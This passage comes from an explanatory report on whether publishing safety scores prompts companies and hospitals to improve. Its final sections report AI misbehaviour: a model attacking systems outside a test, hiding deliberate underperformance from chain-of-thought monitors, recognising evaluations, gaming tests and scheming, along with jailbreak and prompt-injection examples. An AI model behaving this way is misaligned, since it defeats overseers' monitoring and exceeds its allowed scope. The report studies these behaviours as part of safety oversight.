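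The biggest changes came two years later, in June 2020, after mass protests over racial justice in the United States. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its own until there was a federal law. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades in letters to companies and government agencies, so the score probably contributed. But Amazon had known about it for two years, and the timing suggests that the protests prompted the changes.

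### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index applies a similar idea to the companies behind today's language models. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 pieces of information, such as how much computing power it used for training, and give it a point for each one it makes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions of the index.

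| Edition | Average score | Companies | Items scored | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | The original 100 | They searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | The same 100 | Companies submitted reports, which could include new information |
| December 2025 | 40.69 | 13 | 55 new, 36 adapted from earlier items, 9 unchanged | Seven companies submitted reports; the researchers compiled the other six |

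The rise from 2023 to 2024 looks like a response to the Index. The questions had not changed, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items. Much of the rise came from reports companies wrote for the Index, which they probably would not have written unasked. Some disclosures were fairly easy to make, however. For example, several companies simply clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data.

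The fall in scores in 2025 is much harder to interpret because the researchers made many items stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. So a company could publish exactly what it had published the year before and get a lower score.

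The 2025 edition also included four companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists scores of 26 for Alibaba, 32 for DeepSeek, and 14 each for Midjourney and xAI, an average of 21.5. The other nine companies averaged about 49. Adding the four newcomers therefore accounts for roughly half of the apparent 17-point fall, before allowing for the companies that dropped out or the stricter questions.

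The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. A company that writes its own report can include unpublished facts, while researchers who compile one can use only what they find. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and both scored lower. The change in who wrote the report may explain some of Mistral's fall from 55 to 18.

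However, some companies became more secretive despite two years of public scoring. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it remained one of the top scorers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the research team, notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

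The best evidence that the Index influences companies is how they respond to their draft scores before publication. In 2025 the researchers sent every company its draft score and gave it a week to reply. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their information on an average of 18.9 items, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Some of these gains must come from correcting the researchers' mistakes, so the figures overstate how much new information companies disclosed. But Wan and colleagues credit the Index with some new disclosures about how companies protect their models from theft. Of the 13 companies, 8 now publish enough on this subject to earn the point.

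Even here, the company changed what it published. A firm can earn that point by describing the security it already has. It also gets a point for disclosing the level of risk at which it would withhold a model, even if that level is dangerously high. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the Index's history, shows that it discloses a lot about its models. A company with safer models could score 40 if it disclosed less.

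Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Consistent with this, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Yet xAI and Midjourney scored only 14, so a low rank does not embarrass every company equally. The researchers conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. Public scores may therefore work best on companies already somewhat inclined to act.

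The Index can also influence companies through regulation. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition informed the transparency requirements for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. If so, a company that ignored its score could later have to disclose some of the same information by law.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades for their safety practices. This comes closer to scoring safety itself, but it would still be difficult to show that a grade caused a change. If a company publishes a policy to protect whistleblowers a month after a bad grade, it may be responding to the grade, but it may also be preparing for a new law, or have started drafting the policy before the grade came out. The Index grades most of the leading developers,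 which leaves few similar ungraded companies for a comparison like the one with Amazon and Kairos.

### How a score can reward the wrong behaviour

Once people have a reason to raise a measurement, they may find ways to raise it without improving what it was supposed to measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It can happen without cheating or bad intentions.

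In response to Gender Shades, IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only the answers in which its program was more than 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini counted the program's top answer for every face it detected. Leaving out uncertain cases is reasonable if customers also ignore them, but IBM's figure doesn't measure errors on the faces its program was less confident about.

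Language models have the opposite problem, because many benchmarks give them a reason to answer when they are uncertain. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains this with the scoring rules of an exam. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *k* points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from guessing is

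$$p - (1-p)k$$

This is greater than zero, and guessing therefore pays, whenever

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

Most simple accuracy scores don't penalize wrong answers, so guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and not answering earns zero. The model should then guess only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a three-point penalty, that threshold rises to 75%.

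For example, on a test of 100 questions, a model might know the answers to 60 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it admits that it doesn't know those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it can expect to get 10 more right and score 70, but it will also give 30 false answers. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy will rank the guessing model higher. If the test deducted three points for each wrong answer, the guessing model could expect to score −20, and the cautious model would still score 60.

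A developer that makes its model safer by teaching it to admit ignorance may fall in the rankings. How often this deters companies is unclear, because it depends on how much they care about a particular leaderboard. Penalizing wrong answers would not fully solve the problem, because a model still has to estimate its chance of being right before it can decide whether to answer.

Safety benchmarks can also mislead if their scores mostly reflect how capable a model is in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested for this. They combined dozens of models' results on standard capability tests into a single capability score for each model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety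 benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that the more capable model almost always gets the better safety score.

Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Tests of social bias generally correlated less strongly with it. The researchers called presenting the effects of a more capable model as progress in safety "safetywashing".

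A strong correlation makes a benchmark less likely to prompt safety work. If a company expects a poor score to improve with its next, larger model, it has little reason to do safety work in response. When it publishes the better score, the improvement will also look like the result of safety work. The benchmark is still useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the reason. These correlations come from models available in 2024 and may well be different for current models, which developers train in other ways.

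Companies can also choose among many safety benchmarks. A 2026 review by Yu and colleagues covered 210. A developer can report only the few on which its model does well, and readers will not know how the model would have scored on the others.

### Tracing a change back to a score

The documents that companies publish with their models would be the natural place to look for a score that led to a fix. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 12 of 13 companies had published results for their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had evaluated risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Companies may be less willing to publish risk results because evidence of risk can help someone sue them, whereas good capability scores help sell a model.

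The documents contain even less information about why companies adopted particular safeguards. Eight of the 13 companies listed the safeguards they had added after the main stage of training. Five explained which risk each safeguard addressed, and three published evidence that the safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell why a company adopted a safeguard if the company doesn't link it to a risk. To identify what prompted the change, a reader would also need to know when the company found the risk and from which measurement.

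A company can publicly link a change in its system to a public score, as IBM and Microsoft did when they named Gender Shades in announcing their improved programs. Anthropic also explained what prompted its repairs for test-gaming in Claude, but it credited its own monitoring and what it had observed in an earlier model, and did not cite a public score as the cause.

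## Does publishing a measurement produce more improvement than reporting it privately?

The Gender Shades audit could not show whether the companies would have fixed their software after a confidential report. Research on hospitals offers more direct evidence, because local newspapers published some hospitals' results while other hospitals received the same kind of results privately.

*Connections between quality measurement and improvement* (Berwick, James and Coye, 2003) describes two routes from a measurement to better care. The first is selection, in which patients, or whoever pays for their treatment, use the results to choose a better provider. The second is change, in which a hospital uses the results to find and correct what it does badly. Berwick and colleagues thought neither route worked reliably, because the people who could choose between hospitals often lacked the skill, knowledge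 or motivation to use the data, and many hospitals lacked the capacity to improve.

The two routes lead to different predictions about publication. If hospitals improve just because they learn of a fault, a private report should work as well as a public one. If they improve because patients might leave, the results have to be public, and low-rated hospitals should lose patients or at least fear losing them. Later researchers added a third route, reputation. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a systematic review of studies from 2000 to 2020, defines it as improvement a hospital makes to protect its public image. This route also needs publication, but it can work even if no patient leaves.

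### The Wisconsin study

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care for its members' staff, published *QualityCounts*, a safety report on 24 local hospitals. The report compared each hospital's deaths and complications with the number expected given how ill its patients were. It rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on surgery, non-surgical care, hip and knee operations, heart care and childbirth. Most hospitals got the top rating for surgery, but eight did worse than expected in childbirth and three in heart care.

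Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, used this report in an experiment. They had the same data for Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals, and randomly assigned each to receive either a private report on its own performance or no report. They excluded seven hospitals that had closed or had inadequate data, which left 115. About nine months after the public report came out, they asked managers whether their hospital was doing any of seven kinds of improvement work in childbirth care and four kinds in heart care, and which ones.

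Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, then used state records to see how the hospitals' ratings had changed after two years.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth improvement activities after nine months, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Heart-care improvement activities after nine months, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with a poor childbirth rating that were working to reduce haemorrhage | 88% | 27% | 9% |
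| Hospitals with a poor childbirth rating that still had one after two years | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

The most striking difference was in efforts to reduce haemorrhage, the heavy bleeding after delivery that managers thought was a major cause of the poor childbirth ratings. Hospitals that received private reports knew as much about their own ratings as hospitals whose ratings appeared in the newspaper, but they were less than a third as likely to be doing anything about the bleeding.

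Some low-rated hospitals would have improved without any report, because a bad rating is partly due to bad luck that tends not to repeat. The other two groups give a rough estimate of how many would have done so. About a third of the low-rated hospitals that received private reports had a better rating two years later, compared with seven of the eight in the public report.

The ratings also improved where the work had been done. Among the public-report hospitals, the nine whose childbirth rating rose had reported an average of 5.7 improvement activities, and the ten whose rating stayed the same had reported 2.6. (The 2005 paper gives an average of 4.1 activities for the public group, not 3.4. The likely explanation is that four of the 24 hospitals did not deliver babies, and the later figure leaves them out.)

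### How much of the difference came from publication

The comparison that matters most here, between public and private reporting, was not randomised. Hibbard and colleagues could randomise only the 98 hospitals outside the Alliance's area. They randomly assigned those hospitals to receive a private report or no report, but which hospitals appeared in the newspaper depended on location. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care*, a review of the field, calls the study a natural experiment, which is a fair description of the public–private comparison.

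The three groups were similar in size and ratings beforehand. But the Alliance had been pressing its local hospitals to improve for some time, and Hibbard and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them more responsive. Managers in all three groups named the same general priorities (pain control, the use of restraints and the prevention of falls), and the public-report hospitals stood out only in the areas that the report covered. This is some evidence against the idea that they were simply keener on improvement in general.

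The hospitals also differed in more than publication. Hospitals whose results appeared in the newspaper received a detailed private report too, with more about their peers' performance than the version sent to the randomised hospitals. After publication, the Alliance set up a fund for improvement projects, two of which dealt with childbirth. If that money went mainly to local hospitals, it would have widened the gap in the two-year results. A statewide campaign to teach maternity staff about haemorrhage would have narrowed the gap.

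The nine-month figures are based on what managers said. The researchers didn't survey them before the report came out, because they worried that asking about quality would itself prompt improvements. Of those surveyed, 75% responded at the public-report hospitals and 52% at hospitals with no report. The two-year figures come from records of deaths and complications rather than survey answers, though hospitals influence those records through how they code each case. When asked how they expected to raise their scores, 15% of the public-report hospitals said they would do so only by changing how they coded.

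The sample is also small. If two more of the eight low-rated hospitals had failed to improve, the difference from the private group could easily have been due to chance.

One of Hibbard and colleagues' own analyses casts doubt on the main result. When they adjusted for hospital size and for how much the scores varied, hospitals with public and private reports improved by about the same amount, and both improved more than hospitals with no report. They attributed the similarity between the public and private groups to one large regional hospital, the only one in the public group whose childbirth rating fell. When they left it out, the average improvement was 0.69 for public reporting, 0.37 for private reporting and 0.10 for no report, and all the differences were statistically significant.

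Although it is reasonable to check whether a single hospital drives a result, the researchers removed this one after seeing its effect on the model, and it was the clearest failure of public reporting in the study. Because a large hospital treats more patients, its decline may have outweighed an improvement at one or two small ones. It had been rated "as expected" in childbirth, so it had no bad rating in the newspaper to be embarrassed about. The study gives much stronger support to the claim that publication helped hospitals with bad ratings than to any claim about the average patient.

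The private reports did have some effect. The comparison between the private-report and no-report groups is properly randomised, and in the model the private-report group improved significantly more than the no-report group, whether or not the large hospital was included. Among the low-rated hospitals alone, though, a private report made almost no difference.

### Reputation, customers and distrust

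Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays by people whom Alliance employers covered, from the year before the report to the year after, and found that market share did not shift away from low-rated hospitals or towards high-rated ones. With fewer than 50 stays per hospital per year, they could have missed a small shift. Managers at low-rated hospitals in the public report thought it would harm their public image, but they did not think they would lose patients.

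The hospitals had reason to worry about their image. Before the report, 40% of local people could name a poorly rated hospital when asked which ones made more mistakes. Soon afterwards, 63% of those who had seen or heard about the report could, and two years later 46% still could. Almost half of this group had discussed the report with others during those two years, but only 10% had used it to choose or recommend a hospital.

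This evidence suggests that hospitals acted to protect their reputations, though that conclusion rests partly on ruling out other explanations. The Alliance had contracts with every hospital in the area, so a manager who read a bad rating in its report could have feared displeasing a large customer as much as losing the community's good opinion. A study of where patients go would not detect that motive.

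Wisconsin was also an unusual place to test selection. More than 85% of doctors in the Alliance's area worked with a single hospital, so a patient who wanted to change hospitals usually had to change doctors too. Companies that rent a language model can often switch suppliers much more easily. Selection might therefore push AI developers harder than it pushed these hospitals, but only if customers choose models based on safety, and the interviews with product teams suggest that they seldom do.

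Publishing the ratings made hospitals act, but it also made their managers distrust the data. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers at hospitals in the public report rated the data's validity 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 among those who received private reports. Within the public group, managers at the hospitals with the worst childbirth ratings were the most sceptical. This pattern did not appear in the other groups, so the scepticism probably came partly from seeing a bad rating published.

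The hospital managers who thought better of the data did less with it. Interviews, including those with AI practitioners, may therefore be a poor way to find out which measurements matter. A developer might sincerely call a public benchmark worthless and still work hard to avoid coming last on it. This is an inference from hospitals, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI companies.

### What the wider evidence adds

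Two large reviews of public reporting in health care reach different conclusions. *Public Reporting as a Quality Improvement Strategy* (2012), written by researchers in Oregon for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), covers 97 quantitative and 101 qualitative studies. It finds that providers work on quality when their results become public and that the published measures improve over time, but it finds little or no evidence that patients choose providers differently.

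Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, is more doubtful. Its *Impact of public release of performance data* (2018) includes only 12 studies, published up to June 2017. It concludes, with low certainty, that publication may make little or no difference to patients' choices or providers' performance, but may slightly improve some patient outcomes.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which studies each review included. The AHRQ team did not at first exclude any study because of its design, while Cochrane accepted only trials and designs that account for existing trends or use a comparison group. In a simple before-and-after study, any fall in deaths that was already under way is counted as an effect of the report. In its published replies to reviewers, *Comparative Effectiveness Research Review Disposition of Comments Report* (Totten, Wagner and colleagues,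 2012), the AHRQ team agreed to remove wording that implied causation.

Cochrane's doubts are also based on limited evidence. Its finding on provider performance comes from one study of 82 providers, and "low certainty" means that better research could easily change the answer. Neither review was designed to compare public with private reporting, so they are mainly evidence about whether publication works at all.

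One of the AHRQ reviewers rejected the whole question, arguing that publication is only a way of getting information to people, and that what matters is how they use it and for what purpose. This helps explain the mixed results, because a league table in a newspaper and figures on a little-known website both count as public reporting. A Japanese study, *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care for patients with acute myocardial infarction*, matched 135 hospitals in a government reporting project with 135 similar hospitals outside it. Between 2011 and 2013, the change in unadjusted deaths from heart attacks did not differ significantly between the two groups.

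The hospital study that most resembles a software benchmark had a clearer result. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety Performance* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) examined a test of the software that doctors use to order drugs. A clinician enters dangerous orders for imaginary patients, such as a drug the patient is allergic to, and records whether the software gives a warning. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that trigger a warning. The Leapfrog Group runs the test and publishes the results. In 2017 it labeled hospitals that scored 50% or more "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards" and those between 30% and 50% "Substantial Demonstration".

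A hospital that scores 49% is probably much like one that scores 51%, but the two get different labels. Holmgren and Bates therefore compared hospitals just below the line with those just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. Among 1,183 hospitals, those that just missed the better label improved by 8.4 percentage points more over the next year than those that just earned it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 16.8 points, but nearly all of the 60 versions of the analysis they tried gave a statistically significant result.

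Hospitals on both sides of the line also received their percentage scores, so the label seems to have caused the difference. But no group received the label privately, and hospital staff might have responded to it even if nobody else could see it.

Holmgren and Bates attribute the improvement to basic warnings, such as those for allergies, and not to advanced ones that draw on the patient's age or laboratory results. Their figures give little support to that contrast. After adjustment for hospital characteristics, the estimated effect was 8.8 points for basic warnings and 8.7 for advanced ones, though the second estimate was far less precise. The study doesn't show that hospitals started with warnings they could switch on quickly, though it would make sense for them to do so.

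### Conditions that made the public report effective

*QualityCounts* named each hospital, listed the best performers first and marked them with a coloured band, so readers could quickly see which hospitals had done badly. The Alliance distributed it as an insert in the Madison newspaper and sent it to employees' homes, and local papers wrote about it. It was the region's first report of its kind. The childbirth ratings varied enough to interest readers, and patients don't need an explanation to care about deaths and complications.

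Hibbard and colleagues add that hospitals must expect another report within a year or two. Managers in Wisconsin did expect one, and three-quarters of the low-rated hospitals in the public report thought their scores would be better in it, but the Alliance never published it. The expectation may have been enough to prompt improvement for the first two years, but presumably it would not have worked a second time.

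The Wisconsin study can't show which of these conditions mattered, because a single report met all of them. Comparisons within the United Kingdom help a little. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes annual reports in Scotland that compared hospitals' death and readmission rates. The reports were public but hard to interpret, got little publicity and stated that they were not a league table. Evaluators found that hospital staff rarely used them, so publication alone evidently does not achieve much.

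In England, by contrast, the government gave each health service organisation between zero and three stars a year from 2001 to 2005, largely according to whether it had met a few key targets. One key target for ambulance services was to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Three English services met it in the year before they were first given stars, and 26 out of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales had the same target and also published its results, but did not rank organisations. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government there lowered it to 65% and then to 60%.

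The English results are impressive, but hospital managers faced a threat to their jobs as well as public shame. Six of the 12 hospitals that received no stars in the first year lost their chief executives. Bevan and Hamblin say that further research would have to separate the effect of a damaged reputation from that of the threat to managers' jobs. A public AI benchmark doesn't put managers' jobs at risk unless a board, a regulator or a major customer makes those jobs depend on the results.

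A safety benchmark could easily fail to meet several of the Wisconsin conditions. By inference, a test on which every leading model scores between 94% and 96% will embarrass no developer, however many people read the results. A test that reports an abstract index may also cause little embarrassment, because a journalist can't easily explain what a low score means for users. A company that doesn't expect the test to be repeated can wait for people to forget its score. The expectation of a repeat may be the rarest condition, since the benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed seldom updated their tests.

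### Harm and gaming

Publishing results can give a provider a reason to avoid the people who most need help. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying and 10 who each have a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, it falls to 2%, although the surgery is no better and ten people have lost an operation that might have been their best chance. Adjusting the figures for patients' risk reduces this temptation, but a surgeon can often see that a patient is frail in ways the records don't show.

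*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) concluded that public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania led to worse health outcomes, particularly for sicker patients. Holmgren and Bates cite the paper as evidence that public reporting can lead hospitals to avoid such patients.

New York's own figures look much better. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a recent review, reports that risk-adjusted deaths after bypass operations fell from 4.17% to 2.45% between 1989 and 1992. Both findings could be right, because a death rate for bypass operations excludes patients whom surgeons declined to treat. The figure is also a before-and-after comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the report cards. Good, middling and poor performers all improved, yet according to an account of four New York hospitals quoted by Bevan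 and Hamblin, hardly any hospital used the data unless the state had singled it out as a poor performer. If that account is right, the other hospitals must have improved for some reason other than embarrassment.

Such harm may not be common. AHRQ found few studies on the subject, and most of them did not confirm it. Cochrane found no evidence about adverse effects because no study that met its standards had examined them.

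The English ambulance targets show a milder problem, a form of Goodhart's law. Star ratings rewarded services for reaching the most urgent calls within eight minutes but set no eight-minute target for other calls. Only one service reached 75% of those other calls in eight minutes when the ratings began, and only one did in 2004–05. This was partly intended, because the government wanted ambulances to go first to people who might be dying. But inspectors raised concerns about how services were responding to the target, and Hamblin examined the response times for signs of gaming. Ambulances may therefore have sped up less than the reported figures suggest.

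Bevan and Hamblin do not think gaming is a reason to give up on public ratings. They argue that if no one has an incentive to game a measurement, probably no one takes it seriously, so anyone designing a rating that matters should include defences against gaming. The drug-ordering test includes harmless orders so that a hospital can't get a high score by making its software object to everything. It also has a six-hour time limit, and Leapfrog audits the results. Fewer than 1% of hospitals a year are disqualified for running over time or reporting too many false alarms. By the same reasoning, a public test of whether a language model refuses dangerous requests needs to include harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get full marks.

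## When do internal tests and red-team findings lead to a change?

Few people outside an AI developer see its internal test results. The same was true of private hospital reports in Wisconsin, which did little to improve low-rated hospitals. AI developers still act on some internal findings, as Anthropic did when its classifiers detected Claude gaming its tests.

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed record for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development after internal tests showed how well the model could break into computer systems. It also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but released the model without fixing this.

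### From an observation to a repair

When someone notices a problem during a test, a colleague usually repeats the test to rule out a fluke. The company then decides how serious the problem is and gives it to a team that can change the model or the product around it. After that team makes a fix, someone runs the test again.

A finding can easily stall when the people who discover a problem can't fix it themselves. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's experience, describes red-teaming as imitating real attacks on a complete product, not just scoring the model inside it. Suppose a malicious web page tricks a chatbot into revealing customer records. The company could train the model to ignore instructions on web pages or limit which records the chatbot can open. The team that trains the model would make the first fix and the product team would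 make the second, so each may wait for the other to act.

Other findings stall earlier because nobody can tell whether the behaviour would occur outside the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. But Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies the environment as simulated, the finding is much less alarming. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, which does not mention any change made in response.

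A finding's severity rating determines whether it gets attention. OpenAI rates a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse, first by how much forbidden help it unlocks. It then checks whether the jailbroken model can still do the work well, since an attacker gains little from bad code. Four outside firms tried to jailbreak Astra, and none found an attack that met the company's criteria. OpenAI does not report how many lesser attacks they found, or whether it acted on them.

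Even a serious finding leads to a change only if someone has the authority to act on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

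The important part of OpenAI's rule is that the run stops by default when there is doubt. By contrast, some of the product teams that van der Maden and colleagues studied had no agreed response to a bad score. OpenAI has described the rule but has not published how often staff have followed it.

A company can also make a quick fix that reaches only some users. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports weaknesses in some areas of child safety. It largely dealt with them by changing the standing instructions the model receives on claude.ai, and it was working on a fix in the training of later models. Writing new instructions is much faster than training a new model, but the instructions presumably don't protect people who use the model through another company's product.

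Repeating the original test can make a repair look better than it is. OpenAI keeps old jailbreaks and tries them on new models. On one fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist one style of attack, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program it had not used to generate training data.

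Attackers can also keep trying. If a jailbreak works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. In one of its tests, OpenAI therefore gives a model credit only if it withstands every attack in a series.

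### A measured fault with no known repair

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI uses automated monitors to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors become less useful if a model can control what it writes there.

OpenAI tested whether models would follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In another test, OpenAI told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time but Astra less than 11% of the time.

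OpenAI does not know why Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on what the model wrote in its chain of thought. It is looking for a way to reverse the change in future models and for other methods of monitoring. OpenAI trains the model and can read its transcripts but still faces a results-actionability gap, so access to the training process evidently doesn't guarantee a repair.

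OpenAI gives reasons for releasing Astra anyway. The most worrying results came mainly from tests in which the company had told the model to evade the monitors. In other tests, Astra was much more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions. When Astra carried out sabotage on instruction, monitors with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected it far more often than monitors with access only to its reasoning. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to most customer use of Astra with tools.

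This argument is reasonable if the tests of Astra's behaviour are reliable. A model that could hide its misconduct but almost never misbehaves may well be safer than one that misbehaves often and gets caught. But Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found references to being tested in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend).

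### What OpenAI says prompted its changes

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published with Astra, directly links only one set of changes to a finding. OpenAI strengthened its protections because the model had reached the highest level on the company's scale of cyber capability. The main part of the system card links more changes to what prompted them.

| Change | What prompted it, according to OpenAI | Kind of signal |
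|---|---|---|
| **Model and safeguards** | | |
| Stricter controls on training and testing | The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Incident |
| Stronger protection of Astra's files, and monitoring whenever it uses tools | Evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Internal evaluation |
| Monitoring of customers' use for unauthorised actions | Experience of using Astra inside the company | Internal use |
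| Defences against newly found jailbreaks | Searches that found new ways to get help with cyberattacks | Internal red-teaming |
| More training on which biology requests to refuse | Weaknesses in earlier models | Not stated |
| **Tests** | | |
| A test of whether a model attacks systems outside its task | The Hugging Face breach | Incident |
| Tests of whether separate agents contact one another | Observations from the same breach | Incident |
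| A cyber test that uses recently discovered flaws | A perfect score on ExploitBench that memorised flaws may have inflated | Public benchmark |
| A better grading method for SEC-Bench Pro, a public cyber test | Errors in the public grader | Review of a public benchmark |
| Retirement of a protein-binding test | Transcripts in which models worked out a hidden fact from a label | Internal evaluation |
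| Retirement of several older security tests | Scores too high to distinguish recent models | Internal and public tests |

Two of the five changes to the model and its safeguards came from internal tests or red-teaming, one from an incident and one from internal use. The card credits none of the five to a user report, a public benchmark or a commissioned outside tester. Public benchmarks did lead OpenAI to change its tests.

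These numbers depend on how one divides the changes. The protection of Astra's files and the monitoring of its tool use could count as two changes, while the single row on jailbreaks may cover dozens of repairs. The count covers only one model from one company, which had just dealt with a serious breach.

The table probably understates the role of users, because their complaints can become part of an internal test and no longer be labeled as user reports. OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. Astra repeated those errors much less often than Sol. If engineers improved the model after seeing bad results on this test, OpenAI could accurately credit an internal evaluation, even though users had found the errors.

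Outside testers' findings can also lead to changes, even where a developer doesn't credit them with any. OpenAI writes that it tracks and fixes the weaknesses that outside firms report, but it doesn't link specific fixes to specific firms. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gives a clearer example. Apollo Research tested an early version of the model, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic trained the model further before launch and reported that later versions showed much less of this behaviour.

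Apollo's warning came before the further training but may not have caused it. Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched its own observations of the early version, which it thought was too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The company may therefore have already been planning the repair. Apollo's report could still have made the repair more urgent, and it gave Anthropic's staff an independent opinion to cite if anyone wanted to launch sooner.

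### How a cyber result delayed Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in Astra's cyber capabilities. The night before publication, the company concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

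OpenAI used both public and private tests to assess Astra, and the public ones were not enough. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws in a web browser's software. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used one it recalled from its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test that the company built from 20 more recent flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

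Company experts also asked Astra to break into a well-protected browser without giving it any hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. A score alone might have hidden this mistake, and the mistake would have made the finding easy to dismiss. The experts gave the company much stronger evidence by repeating the attack on the official release.

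Irregular, an outside security firm, got slightly more reassuring results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level.

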